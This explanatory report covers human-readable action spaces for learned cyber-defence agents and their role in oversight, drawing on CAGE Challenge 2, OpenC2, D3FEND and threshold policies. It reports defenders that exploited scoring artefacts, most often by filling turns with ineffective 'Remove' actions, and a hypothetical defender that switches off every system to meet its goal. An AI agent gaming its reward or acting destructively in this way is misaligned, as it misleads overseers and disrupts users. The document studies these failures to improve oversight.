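# Human-readable actions for learned cyber defenders and their role in oversight

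## What a readable defensive action is, and the argument for it

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to respond to an intrusion in a computer network without waiting for a person to direct it. The software may cut a computer off from the network, restart it, reinstall it from a clean copy or disable a user's account. In many organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) watches the alerts and takes these steps, partly by hand and partly with rules its engineers wrote. A learned defender is a program that learns through training which response to choose, instead of following such rules. It may have learned by trial and error in a simulated network, or it may be a language model.

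In principle, a learned defender could issue any command that an administrator can type, but designers usually give it a short list of actions, such as isolating a computer, restarting it, or placing a decoy (a fake service meant to mislead an intruder and raise an alert). An action is readable to the extent that a person on the security team can tell from its entry on the list what the program is about to do or has just done. Whether readability is worth having is a practical question, because a short list of plainly named actions may keep the defender from doing the most useful thing, and people can still misunderstand what a plainly named action does.

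### How a learned defender works

Most research on learned defenders uses reinforcement learning, which trains a defender by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the defender receives an observation of the computer network, picks one action from its action space (the set of actions it may choose from), and gets a reward and the next observation. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, is often a neural network. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

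The usual mathematical form, which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out for network defence, is a Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

Here S is the set of states the network can be in, A is the action space, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the set of possible rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A real defender never sees the whole state of a network, so researchers add a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them, and call the result partially observable.

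Hicks and colleagues describe the action space in most research simulators as a list of high-level operations such as scan, deny and restore. The observation may be only one bit per host (one computer or server), showing whether anything has detected a compromise there. Experts set the reward by hand, for instance −2 when an intruder takes a host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving things alone. These values reflect a judgement about how much disruption is acceptable to recover a host, and that judgement can be wrong. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a defender whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, and which achieves this by turning them all off. Every action of that defender would be readable, so readability does not fix a bad reward, though it might let someone notice one early.

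Readability depends on A in the formula, the set of available actions. A network doesn't come with such a set, so someone has to decide which operations to offer and how to group and name them. Administrators work through consoles and command lines that accept an almost endless variety of instructions. By CSET's count, even ten computers with ten programs each and ten security settings per program give a thousand possible actions, roughly three times the number of moves open to a player of the board game Go.

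### The parts of an action

An action's name in the action space is only a label. Its meaning in operation, called its action semantics, has six parts: the target it acts on, the preconditions for it to work, the implementation, the effect, the side effects, and how to return the system to its earlier state (reversal or rollback).

The learned defender FOE-Dreamer shows how much a short list of actions can leave unspecified. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained it on a test network of eight virtual machines running real server software, with scripted attackers and users. Every five seconds the defender receives, for each host, the number of new alerts, whether the host is up, whether a decoy is active on it, whether any trap has fired, and the times of exploit attempts and decoy contacts. These data don't include whether an intruder is present. The reward is a single number that combines penalties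 for the attacker's progress and for disruption to users. One run lasts 100 steps, or about eight minutes.

| Action | Implementation | Effect | Side effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Changes the host's security-group membership | Other parts of the network cannot reach the host | Users cannot reach it either | No action listed |
| Disrupt | Reboots the host over a remote login | Clears what the intruder holds in memory | Ends active user sessions | None; users must log in again |
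| Monitor | Makes the host's logs more detailed | Later alert counts become more reliable | None for users | No action listed |
| Deceive | Starts a decoy login service with weak passwords, or plants a fake program that appears to grant administrator rights | Lures or frightens off the intruder | Uses up a limited stock of decoys | No action listed |
| Null | Does nothing | None | The intruder may carry on | Nothing to undo |

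Isolate is well named and simple to implement. It moves a machine to a different security group, which is a set of firewall rules in OpenStack, the cloud software under the test network. Undoing the change is technically easy, but Du and Kiekintveld list no action that returns a host to its old group, so on the published definitions a person or another program would have to do it. They also report that the policy sometimes fails by alternating between Isolate and a "Restore-by-reboot" loop, which suggests that a reboot may also bring an isolated host back into service. The definition of Disrupt does not include that effect, so an operator who had only the definitions could not tell whether a reboot reverses isolation.

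Disrupt is a worse name because a reader might take it to mean that the defender breaks the intruder's connection, but the action restarts the machine. Restarting also does less than the name suggests. In Du and Kiekintveld's running example, the attacker rewrites a script on disk that the system runs at set times with administrator rights, and a restart clears the machine's memory but leaves that script in place. The name also doesn't indicate that the action works only if the host still accepts a login from the defender's controller, since the reboot command travels over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login.

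The action name "Deceive" covers two operations. Du and Kiekintveld counted six action categories when they tested how well they could recover the defender's choices from its internal state, although the action space nominally has five. A decoy's effect also depends on the attacker. One scripted attacker abandons a host at the first suspicious sign, while the other continues if the target looks valuable. Deceive also requires an unused decoy, which the name doesn't show. Against the bolder attacker, the defender sometimes used both of its decoys within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to a second host.

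An action's effect, P(s′ | s, a), therefore always depends on both the action a and the state s, which includes the intruder.

### Name, effect, reason and execution

Suppose the defender's log contains the line "Isolate, PublicWeb1", where PublicWeb1 is one of the test network's two public web servers. Four separate things might be readable here: the action's name, its effect, the reason for it, and whether it ran.

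The written action gives its name and target but not its effect. Anyone with the action's definition can work out that both the intruder and the website's visitors will lose access to the server.

FOE-Dreamer does not output reasons for its actions. Its policy works on lists of numbers computed from recent observations. Du and Kiekintveld found some order in these numbers. One part accounted for 72 to 79 percent of the variation in user activity, and from another they could recover the defender's own action 71 percent of the time, against 17 percent by chance. These results describe how the model arranges information on average, so they would not tell the person on shift why the defender isolated the web server at 10:14. The reason matters because, in their scenario, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance. Someone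 who knows the action's name and effect still cannot tell whether the defender mistook a health check for reconnaissance.

Knowing which action the defender chose does not establish whether that action ran. Isolate takes effect in under a second, but Disrupt takes two to six seconds depending on the load, and the defender chooses an action every five seconds, so the next decision can be due before the last action has finished. Alexander Kott, a US Army researcher who co-chaired a NATO workshop on such software, describes a design with two separate checks in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023). One function checks the execution status of each action, and any status other than "done" triggers a correction. The other checks whether the environment changed as the plan predicted, since a host can reboot successfully and still have the intruder on it.

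### The case for readable actions

People worried about what such programs might do before the present systems existed. In October 2017 a NATO research group met in Prague to discuss intelligent agents for cyber defence. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of that meeting, lists eight questions that the participants thought especially important, including how to ensure that an agent "will not take undesirable destructive actions" and how it would collaborate with humans.

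Three of the contributors, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner, assess the risk of destructive actions by how much harm a system could do and how far that harm could reach. They describe some researchers as wanting to build limits into the agent from the start, and others as wanting to add them only after the agent has had the chance to find, in simulation, solutions that no person would have thought to define. The three treat restriction as the first design decision to consider, but concede that a restricted agent may fail at its mission. A short action space is a restriction of this kind. A defender with no "delete" on its list cannot delete anything, provided that none of its other actions deletes something as a side effect. Such side effects are a reason to want the full semantics of each action, not only its name.

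On collaboration, the report by Kott and colleagues recommends that an agent tell other systems which actions it took and what effects it expected, including whom and what it has blocked. It also outlines several levels of human involvement. At the lowest level, the agent runs reflex routines that the operator cannot override. At the next level, it runs routines with a default response that the operator knows beforehand and can override when communications permit. Knowing the routine in advance helps in both cases, because even an operator who cannot stop an automatic isolation can plan around it.

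Kott argues in the later chapter that users must weigh the risk of letting a defender act against the losses that follow if it does nothing. A defender exists to change things on a computer, so it may break a friendly machine, disable needed software or corrupt data, and no design removes that possibility entirely. In the simplest terms, if p is the probability that an intruder is present, L the loss that the action would then prevent and C the harm the action itself does, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. Readable semantics matter mainly for C, because nobody can estimate the harm done by "Disrupt" without knowing that it ends every user's session.

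In the same chapter, Kott rejects the idea that a person could watch the defender and step in, which many readers would take to be the point of readability. Kott compares this to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice and probably less alert than the software, and human reflexes are even less suited to cyber defence than to driving because there is so much information and events are so brief. On this view, people should influence the defender before deployment through goals, training data and tests, and afterwards by adjusting its goals and constraints at a deliberate pace. Readability still has a role, because Kott expects users to come to trust a defender by watching what it did and why over many incidents. Designers can help by having it report its actions, its decision process and the information it used.

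The car analogy is weaker than it seems, because not every response has to happen within seconds. CSET's interviewees pointed out that large file transfers take time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. Some tasks could therefore stay at human speed.

CSET produced its study in 2023 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute in London, after interviews with 23 experts. Three of its requirements for a trustworthy system concern what operators can read and do. Auditability means that the system records its decisions, actions and rationale so that people can later review them, including whether an action was lawful and proportionate. The record must therefore give the reason for each action as well as its name. Observability means that the system gives operators enough data for an accurate and current picture of events.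 Directability means that operators can redirect the system or shut it down. This requires a vocabulary shared by operators and the system, since an operator can hardly order a defender to isolate a host when its only actions are changes to individual firewall settings.

CSET also notes that a defender which waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage. But some actions, such as stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer, are risky, and even human defenders rarely have full freedom to take them. CSET suggests setting levels of autonomy according to how complex an action is and how much damage an error would do. I think this is the best practical argument for readable actions, because a rule that requires approval for wiping a computer but not for isolating it can exist only if wiping and isolating are separate entries on the list of actions.

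The NATO report and Kott's chapter argue from design, and CSET's requirements come from literature and interviews. None of the three tested whether operators decide better or faster when they can read a defender's actions. Legal responsibility for a wrong response is a separate question.

### Shared vocabularies

If every designer invents their own action names, readers have to learn a new set for each defender, and two teams can use different names for the same action, such as "Disrupt" and "restart". Three public vocabularies each address a different part of this problem.

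OpenC2, short for Open Command and Control, is a language for sending orders to security devices. OASIS, a body that publishes open technical standards, includes this example in its May 2024 draft of version 2.0, here with the long file fingerprint cut short:

```
{
  "action": "deny",
  "target": {
    "file": { "hashes": { "sha256": "22fe72a3..." } }
  }
}
```

The command orders a device to deny one file, identified by its fingerprint. Every command must have an action and a target. The sender may add arguments such as a start time or a duration. A duration works as a simple rollback, because a one-hour block ends without anyone having to lift it. The device can send back a response, which includes at least a status code for the result. OpenC2 therefore covers the action's name and target, and much of what is needed to tell whether the action ran.

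An OpenC2 command does not give the reason for an action. The language assumes that someone has already detected the event, decided to act and found the action warranted. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) calls such a language "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response. The command also does not determine the exact effect. A sender can omit the field that specifies the type of device function, which leaves the tactics to the recipient. CSET observes that each OpenC2 action can have many implementations. The vocabulary would still improve on some custom action names. FOE-Dreamer's Isolate corresponds roughly to OpenC2's "contain", and its Disrupt to the plainer "restart".

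D3FEND, from the American research organisation MITRE, is closer to a reference dictionary. Its stated main goal is to provide a standard vocabulary for what defensive security technology does. It began as a beta release in June 2021 and reached version 1.0 in January 2025 with funding from the National Security Agency and the US defence department, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *MITRE launches D3FEND 1.0, a milestone in cybersecurity ontology* (2025). It groups more than 200 techniques under seven headings: Model, Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive, Evict and Restore. Each technique has a definition and a list of the things it acts on, such as files, processes or network traffic, as ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* explains. Separating Evict (remove the threat) from Restore (return the system to a better state) is useful for a defender's action space, because the two can differ greatly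 in how much they disrupt the people using the machine.

Responding to an incident often takes several steps, so security teams write playbooks, which are sequences of steps for a given kind of incident. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* defines a common format so that organisations can exchange playbooks and run them on different products. Each step can contain commands, which an "agent", meaning any person or system that executes the step, carries out against a target. Steps can run in sequence or in parallel, and can depend on conditions such as "if" and "while". When a playbook has conditions, the branch it followed shows which condition held, and this gives part of the reason for the response. If a learned defender chose the playbook, the playbook doesn't explain that choice.

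### What a short list can cost

In November 2025 Hicks and colleagues brought together 25 specialists from universities, industry and government to discuss how to build training environments for learned defenders. Their guidance gives reasons not to adopt a standard vocabulary wholesale, though it does not rule out named actions that someone has tested. Fine-grained actions produce a large action space, which makes a good policy harder to learn. They warn that coarse actions, such as those in D3FEND and OpenC2, could keep the defender from making decisions that matter and break the link between cause and effect in training. They recommend choosing a level of detail that fits the operator's role and the problem, checking it against real practice, and mapping each action to actual behaviour in a realistic copy of the network. They also advise designers to start small and add detail gradually.

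The trade-off has a simple formal core. Let V(A) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach with action space A, with the network, the observations and the reward unchanged. Let A′ be a smaller set of allowed actions contained in A. Every policy that uses only A′ is also a policy for A, one that happens never to pick the other actions. Therefore

V(A′) ≤ V(A)

Restricting a defender can never raise the best score it could possibly achieve. Actual training falls short of the best, however. Write e(A, n) for the shortfall after n training steps, so that the trained defender scores V(A) − e(A, n). The smaller set comes out ahead when

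e(A, n) − e(A′, n) > V(A) − V(A′)

that is, when the restriction saves more in learning errors than it gives up in possibilities.

For example, suppose a defender has two actions, Remove and Restore, named after those in the simulators from CAGE, a series of public research competitions. Remove carries no penalty but ends an intruder's access only if the intruder lacks administrator rights. Restore returns the host to a known clean state, which clears any intruder but interrupts the users, and carries a penalty of 1 point. Out of ten infections, seven give the intruder ordinary access and three give administrator rights. A defender that can tell the two kinds apart uses Remove seven times and Restore three times, for a total penalty of 3. If the designer merges the two actions into a single "Clean" action that always restores the host, the total penalty rises to 10, and "Clean" is no easier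 to read than "Remove" or "Restore".

A designer might avoid the loss by letting "Clean" decide internally which operation to run. The penalty drops back to 3, but the log shows only "Clean", so an operator can no longer tell whether the users of that host were interrupted.

The advantage of separate actions also depends on what the defender can see and how well it has learned. Suppose each privileged intruder that Remove fails to evict causes a loss of 8. A half-trained defender that mistakes one of the three privileged infections for an ordinary one loses 2 from two restorations and 8 from the mistake, for a total of 10, the same as always restoring. With two mistakes it loses 17. If the defender cannot tell from its observations which infections are privileged, using Remove every time loses 24, so the best policy is to always restore, and having Remove as a separate action gives no advantage.

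Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, report that current methods tend to produce better defenders when there are fewer actions to choose from, and they propose several specialised defenders instead of one that does everything. According to CSET, the simulator in the second CAGE competition offered 158 defensive actions, and the winning entry chose from only 36. A small set of actions is hard to expand later because a neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs, and Oesch and colleagues note that adding an action generally means retraining from scratch. They also consider it an open question which automated actions a real SOC's policies would permit.

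A great deal evidently depends on how well a defender uses a short list of actions. Against the cautious attacker, FOE-Dreamer's total penalty averaged 48, compared with 102 for Rainbow, a standard learning method that had the same actions and the same three days of training. Du and Kiekintveld ran no version with a finer action space, so the loss in performance from using a short list on their network, the difference between V(A) and V(A′), is unknown.

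Masking actions that make no sense at the moment, such as planting a decoy when none is left, shrinks the defender's set of choices with little or no loss in performance. Hicks and colleagues recommend this because a defender otherwise wastes training time on choices with no value, and they cite earlier work that derives the masks from written preconditions. If a mask hides only actions that could not have worked, the best achievable score stays the same. But a mask built on a wrong precondition can hide the one action that would have helped. They also recommend that, where the real network allows it, an action should have a visible effect in the defender's later observations, because success is never guaranteed in deployment and a defender learns nothing from an action whose result it cannot see.

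## CAGE Challenge 2: named actions that often had no effect

CAGE Challenge 2 was a public competition in 2022 in which researchers submitted programs to defend a simulated company network. It runs on CybORG, a simulator from The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries. Researchers still train defenders on it, as in *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026). The defender's actions have plain names such as Analyse, Remove and Restore, and the simulator stores the true condition of every host, so researchers can check whether an action did what its name suggests.

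### The network, the attackers and the score

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 13 hosts that supports a factory. The user subnet has five ordinary computers. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three hosts and the Operational Server, which the factory needs in order to run. The attacker starts every episode with administrator rights on one user computer, User0, and the defender cannot evict it from there. An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the defender takes one action per step.

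The attacker has to discover the hosts on a subnet, find the services on one of them, exploit a weakness and then escalate to administrator rights. Escalation always succeeds unless the defender removes the attacker first. With administrator rights on the Operational Server, the attacker can disrupt the factory with an action called Impact. The scripted attacker B-line already has a map of the network and takes the shortest route to that server. Meander has no map and tries to gain administrator rights on every host in a subnet before moving to the next subnet. A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a quiet network alone.

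The reward at each step is never above zero:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

Here h is the number of user computers and operational hosts on which the attacker has administrator rights, minus 1 for User0. The number of such hosts among the enterprise servers and the Operational Server is s, r is 1 if the defender restored a host in that step, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the Operational Server. One Restore therefore carries the same penalty as leaving a user computer under the attacker's control for ten steps. Remove carries no penalty but uses the defender's turn.

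### Six verbs, 145 entries

The defender has six verbs. Sleep does nothing, Monitor scans the whole network and Analyse examines one host closely. Remove, Restore and Decoy each act on one host. Decoy comes in eight types, one for each kind of fake service, so eleven actions need a target, and any of the 13 hosts can be that target. With Sleep and Monitor this gives 2 + 11 × 13 = 145 entries. (CSET's count of 158 is what a twelfth action with a target would produce.)

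Many of the entries cannot do anything, because a decoy has to suit the host's operating system and its free ports. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) presents a repaired version of the simulator, with a table of the decoys that fit each host. By that table, only 33 of the 104 decoy entries pair a suitable decoy with a host the defender can act on. The paper also reports that the original code misidentified the decoy for Vsftpd, a file-transfer server, as the decoy for the web server Apache.

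"Remove" fails against an intruder with administrator rights, which its name doesn't indicate. According to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* code repository, it also fails if the service the intruder exploited runs under an administrator account. In the guide's list of services, the Operational Server, the other three operational hosts and one of the enterprise servers each have only one service, which runs under an administrator account. If the list is right, "Remove, Operational Server" can never evict an intruder who got in by exploiting that server's service.

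The defender sees 52 bits, four for each host. According to the guide, the four bits form one of five patterns: no activity, a scan, an exploit in the previous step, an exploit in an earlier step, or a Remove by the defender. The simulator reports most exploits with 95 percent probability. The defender cannot tell from these patterns whether an intruder has administrator rights, which determines whether Remove is enough.

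### What the actions did

Kiely and colleagues logged both sides' actions at every step and compared how often each entry used each type of action. The top entry in their results, very probably team CardiffUni's, placed few decoys and relied on Analyse and Remove. They called this approach highly effective, as long as the defender could identify the host under attack. They also cautioned that two entries with similar counts might have different strategies, because the counts don't include the state of the network.

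In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) supplied that information for CardiffUni and Mindrake, another leading entry. They ran nine configurations of 1,000 episodes each, the same size as the official evaluation, which paired three attackers with three episode lengths. They recorded the true state of every host before and after each defensive action, so they could judge each action by the condition of its target.

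About 56 percent of CardiffUni's actions were Remove, but only about one Remove in 215 targeted a host where it could work. Those Removes made up 0.26 percent of all its actions, compared with 0.12 percent for Mindrake. Episodes against Sleep, which offer nothing to remove, would lower such an average, but if they make up a third of the total, excluding them raises CardiffUni's figure only to about 0.39 percent. The top entry still lost only about 14 points to B-line over 100 steps, so something other than Remove must have been protecting the network.

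In the best case, decoys blocked 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker administrator rights. When an exploit gives those rights immediately, the defender can evict the intruder only with Restore, which carries a 1-point penalty. A decoy that absorbs such an exploit therefore protects the host and avoids the penalty. Kiely and colleagues also note that the defender can place a decoy in one step, while the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that the service is fake.

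Restore, by contrast, was often stronger than necessary. About 65 to 70 percent of Restores were used on hosts where the intruder had only ordinary access, so Remove, which carries no penalty, would have been enough. One likely reason is that the defender cannot tell whether an intruder has more than ordinary access. The earlier worked example favoured Restore in that case.

Some of these Restores may also be less wasteful than they look because of a simulator rule. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, when attacker and defender act on the same host in the same step, escalation takes precedence over Remove but not over Restore. Remove may therefore fail against an intruder that had only ordinary access when the step began, so a defender that expects an escalation has a reason to choose Restore despite its penalty.

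### Why the log of names hid this

A log of names has two entries, Remove and Restore, for six different situations:

| Logged action | True state of the host | Effect on the intruder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | No intruder | None | 0 |
| Remove | Intruder with ordinary access | Evicts it | 0 |
| Remove | Intruder with administrator rights | None | 0 |
| Restore | No intruder | None | 1 |
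| Restore | Intruder with ordinary access | Evicts it, as Remove could have | 1 |
| Restore | Intruder with administrator rights | Evicts it | 1 |

Someone who reads "Remove, User3" in the log knows the action and its target, but not which of the first three rows applies. Counting the entries doesn't help, because a defender that evicts an intruder with every Remove can have the same counts as one that evicts nobody. The reader also can't tell from the log whether a Restore was unnecessary, since that depends on the intruder's level of access just before the action.

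Adding a result code to the log would not have helped with the original simulator. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, the simulator reported every Remove as successful whether or not it had worked, and the repaired version corrects this error. The defender's observation didn't show whether Remove had worked either, because the pattern for Remove shows only that the defender applied it. Of the two checks in Kott's design, the check on execution status would have passed a Remove that had no effect, and only the check on changes in the environment could have caught it.

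*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web interface for this simulator that shows, for any step, both sides' actions, the network as the defender perceives it and the network as it really is. Tholl and colleagues argue that the reward alone hides repetitive or lopsided behaviour, and a chart of action frequencies would have shown CardiffUni's reliance on Remove. To see that most of those Removes had no effect, however, a user has to open individual steps and compare the two views of the network. Tholl and colleagues did not test whether the tool helps people diagnose defenders better. It also requires the true state of the network, which nobody has outside a simulator.

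### Whether a useless but free action matters

This matters little inside the simulator. The reward penalizes neither Sleep nor Remove, so a defender has no incentive to choose Sleep over a Remove that does nothing, and much of CardiffUni's 56 percent may just be its way of passing the turn. Some of these Removes could even be sensible, since about one exploit in twenty goes unreported and a Remove on a host that looks clean guards against a missed one. The only drawback is that it uses a turn the defender could have spent on a decoy or an analysis.

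On a real network, the same actions would be harder to justify. Ending an intruder's access means ending sessions or processes, and on a host with no intruder these belong to someone at work. The harm C from the previous section is then above zero, while the chance p that an intruder is present is tiny, so most of these actions would fail the test p × L > C. Claypoole and colleagues also discuss how realistic it is to give Remove and Restore fixed penalties. In the challenge, restoring a lightly used laptop carries the same one-point penalty as restoring a busy server.

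Ineffective Remove actions would make oversight harder even if they did no harm. An analyst reading the record of a 100-step incident would find about 56 entries that look like evictions, nearly all of which had no effect. A person who had to approve each Remove would receive about 215 requests for every one that could succeed. The readable name makes this worse in one respect, because "Remove" can lead a reader to assume that there was something to remove.

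Useless actions can also be a sign that a defender has adapted to its simulator. A defender that fills its turns with Remove because Remove carried no penalty has learned about the scoring rather than about intruders. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained on such artefacts may do very well in simulation and behave unpredictably on a real network.

Designers can prevent some of these ineffective actions by making an action available only when its precondition is met. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) mask Remove and Restore, making them unavailable until the defender has detected a threat. They reason that Remove has nothing to act on without a threat, and that operational networks do not permit an action as disruptive as Restore unless an intruder persists on the host. They add that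 too much masking may keep a defender from discovering its own strategies. Masking based on detection also prevents the defender from using Remove as a precaution on a host where the sensors missed an intruder.

### Adding the actions operators use

The six verbs leave out steps that security staff take routinely, such as unplugging a machine or updating its software. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added three such actions, including Isolate, which cuts a host off from every other host, and Unisolate, which reconnects it. FOE-Dreamer's list of actions had no such explicit reversal. The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user computer, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational host. An intruder on an isolated host stays there and can resume the attack after Unisolate, so the defender still has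 to use Remove or Restore. The defender's observation includes which hosts are isolated.

The third addition, Patch, matches its name less closely. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, the probability that an exploit or escalation against it fails. The score starts at 0. Each Patch raises it by 0.3, and each attempt by the attacker lowers it by 0.35, to represent what the attacker learns by probing. A real software update doesn't wear off like this, so an operator who assumed that a patched host stays patched would misjudge what the defender had achieved.

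Tholl and colleagues also dropped all the decoys and Monitor, which the simulator runs after every step anyway. In their view, honeypots (decoy systems) belong in a network before an attack and have less impact than Remove or Restore. Claypoole and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, at least in this simulator, where the leading entries' Removes almost never worked and decoys stopped most of the dangerous exploits. The new action list is closer to a human operator's, but it lacks decoys, which had protected the network best.

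The training results show that a standard learning method can cope with the new list. Tholl and colleagues first compared two methods over runs of 150 episodes. The best version of PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, averaged a reward of −48 in its last ten episodes. The best version of DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, averaged −108. The researchers then tuned PPO further and trained it ten times in both the old and the new environment. In both, it settled on what they describe as a roughly equivalent, favourable policy. However, the reward scales differ, so an improvement from −200 to −50 in the old environment corresponds to one from 3.68 to 60.92 in the new one. They did not report how often the defender used Isolate or Patch, or whether those actions stopped an attack, so it is unclear whether the more realistic names came with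 useful behaviour.

### How the reward changes the use of Restore

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found a case where removing the penalty for Restore, rather than raising it, worked better against overuse of the action. They trained PPO defenders against B-line on MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation of the challenge, using the standard reward and three simpler ones that penalize no action. The "sparse positive" reward gives +1 whenever the attacker holds no host beyond its starting point. The "sparse negative" reward gives −1 whenever the attacker disrupts the Operational Server, and a third reward combines the two. For each reward, they trained 25 defenders and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

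Rewards on different scales are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues scored every defender by the number of compromised hosts. They counted these hosts in the middle and at the end of each step and used the higher count. If an attacker compromises a third host and the defender cleans it before the step ends, the score is 3, although the usual observation would show 2.

| Reward in training | Compromised hosts | Restores per 100 steps | Restores on user computers | Removes per 100 steps | Disruptions of the Operational Server per episode |
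|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.41 | 85.6 | 16.3 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 15.4 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 1.35 | 75.2 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 2.56 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 28.6 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.93 |

The defenders penalized for each Restore used it most. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the relative sizes of the penalties. A Restore loses the defender 1 point, while a compromised user computer loses it only 0.1 per step, so cleaning user computers rarely seems worthwhile in the short run. The intruder then moves on to the enterprise servers, where each compromise loses a full point per step. The defender restores those repeatedly, and 57 of its 86 Restores were on enterprise hosts. With the sparse positive reward, the defender restored mostly user computers and kept the intruder there.

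The sparse negative defenders restored least and protected the network worst, so using few Restores does not by itself make a defender good. With the sparse positive defenders, the attacker disrupted the Operational Server about nine times as often as under the standard reward, which would matter to a factory. Even their 66 Restores in 100 steps would be intolerable in an office, where each one interrupts someone's work.

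In a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, the same kind of sparse positive reward did not reliably reduce the use of Restore. When the attacker moved first in each step, defenders trained with this reward restored a host in all 100 steps, compared with 81 for defenders trained with a reward that penalized actions. When the defender moved first, those trained with the sparse positive reward restored a host less than once per episode and placed decoys in nearly every step. This change in behavior came from the order of moves, a convention of the simulator that has no counterpart on a real network.

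The comparison on MiniCAGE also has a weak baseline. Defenders with the standard reward scored an average of −0.99 per step, or −99 per episode, mostly from penalties for their own Restores. The top competition entry lost only about 14 points against the same attacker over the same number of steps, so it cannot have restored more than about 14 times. Martinez and colleagues report a final score of −21.5 for ordinary PPO against B-line on Challenge 2 with the standard reward. These groups used different simulator versions and training settings, and Bates and colleagues deliberately left their settings untuned. Still, well-trained defenders can use Restore sparingly under the standard reward, so the penalty for Restore cannot by itself explain the 86 Restores per episode.

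## Thresholds and behaviour trees: making the decision rule readable

The defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 had plainly named actions, but nobody could tell from the names when a defender would use them. The rule that turned 52 bits of observation into "Restore, Enterprise1" was a neural network. If operators could read that rule, they could check it before deployment, predict the next action during an incident, and see afterwards which evidence triggered it.

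### Stopping at a threshold

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, obtained a readable rule by simplifying the problem until its best solution was simple. Their defender can only "continue" or "stop", and each stop triggers a defensive measure that interrupts service. The defender guards a network that serves clients through a public gateway, which an intruder can also use. Every 30 seconds it receives counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. Optimal stopping is the theory of when to act on evidence that arrives gradually, such as when to sell an asset.

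The defender sums up its evidence in one number, the belief b, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything observed so far. Hammar and Stadler assume that an intrusion starts in any given step with probability 0.01. At each step the defender first allows for a new intrusion,

q = b + (1 − b) × 0.01

and then weighs the latest alerts:

b′ = q·f₁ / (q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₀)

Here f₁ is the probability of seeing those alert and login counts during an intrusion, and f₀ is the probability of seeing them when there is none. Suppose q is 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, and the latest alerts are twelve times as likely during an intrusion as without one. The odds become 12 to 99, a belief of 0.11. A second batch of the same kind makes them 144 to 99, a belief of 0.59. Allowing for an intrusion that starts between the two batches raises this only to 0.61. A defender with a threshold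 of 0.5 therefore continues after the first batch and stops after the second. With a threshold of 0.75, it would wait for a third batch, which takes the belief to about 0.95.

For a single decision, the condition p × L > C from the first section rearranges to a threshold, p > C/L, so acting is worthwhile once the probability of an intruder passes a fixed level. Hammar and Stadler proved that a threshold is still enough in their model when the defender can also wait for more evidence, an option that could in principle make the best rule much more complicated. A defender with one stop always has an optimal policy of the form "stop when b is at least α", so an operator can read the whole policy as one number. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) contains a first version of this result.

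With several stops the proof needs a further condition: the ratio f₁/f₀ must never fall as the alert counts rise, so that more alerts always point more strongly to an intrusion. (The technical name is "totally positive of order 2".) Each stop then has its own threshold, and the thresholds rise, or at least never fall, as the defender uses up its stops. For three stops,

α₃ ≤ α₂ ≤ α₁

where the subscript is the number of stops left. The last stop requires the most certainty. An attacker who switches off logging could break the condition, because an unusual silence would then be evidence of an intrusion. The proof would no longer rule out a policy that stops at a belief of 0.4, continues at 0.6 and stops again at 0.8, and nobody could summarise that policy as a threshold.

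Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a network with 31 components and recorded 21,000 time steps of alerts and logins. They used these data to estimate f₁ and f₀, trained the defender in a fast simulator, and tested it both in the simulator and on the copy. Training changes only the thresholds. The algorithm creates two versions of them, shifted slightly in opposite directions, plays one episode with each, and moves the thresholds towards the version that scored better.

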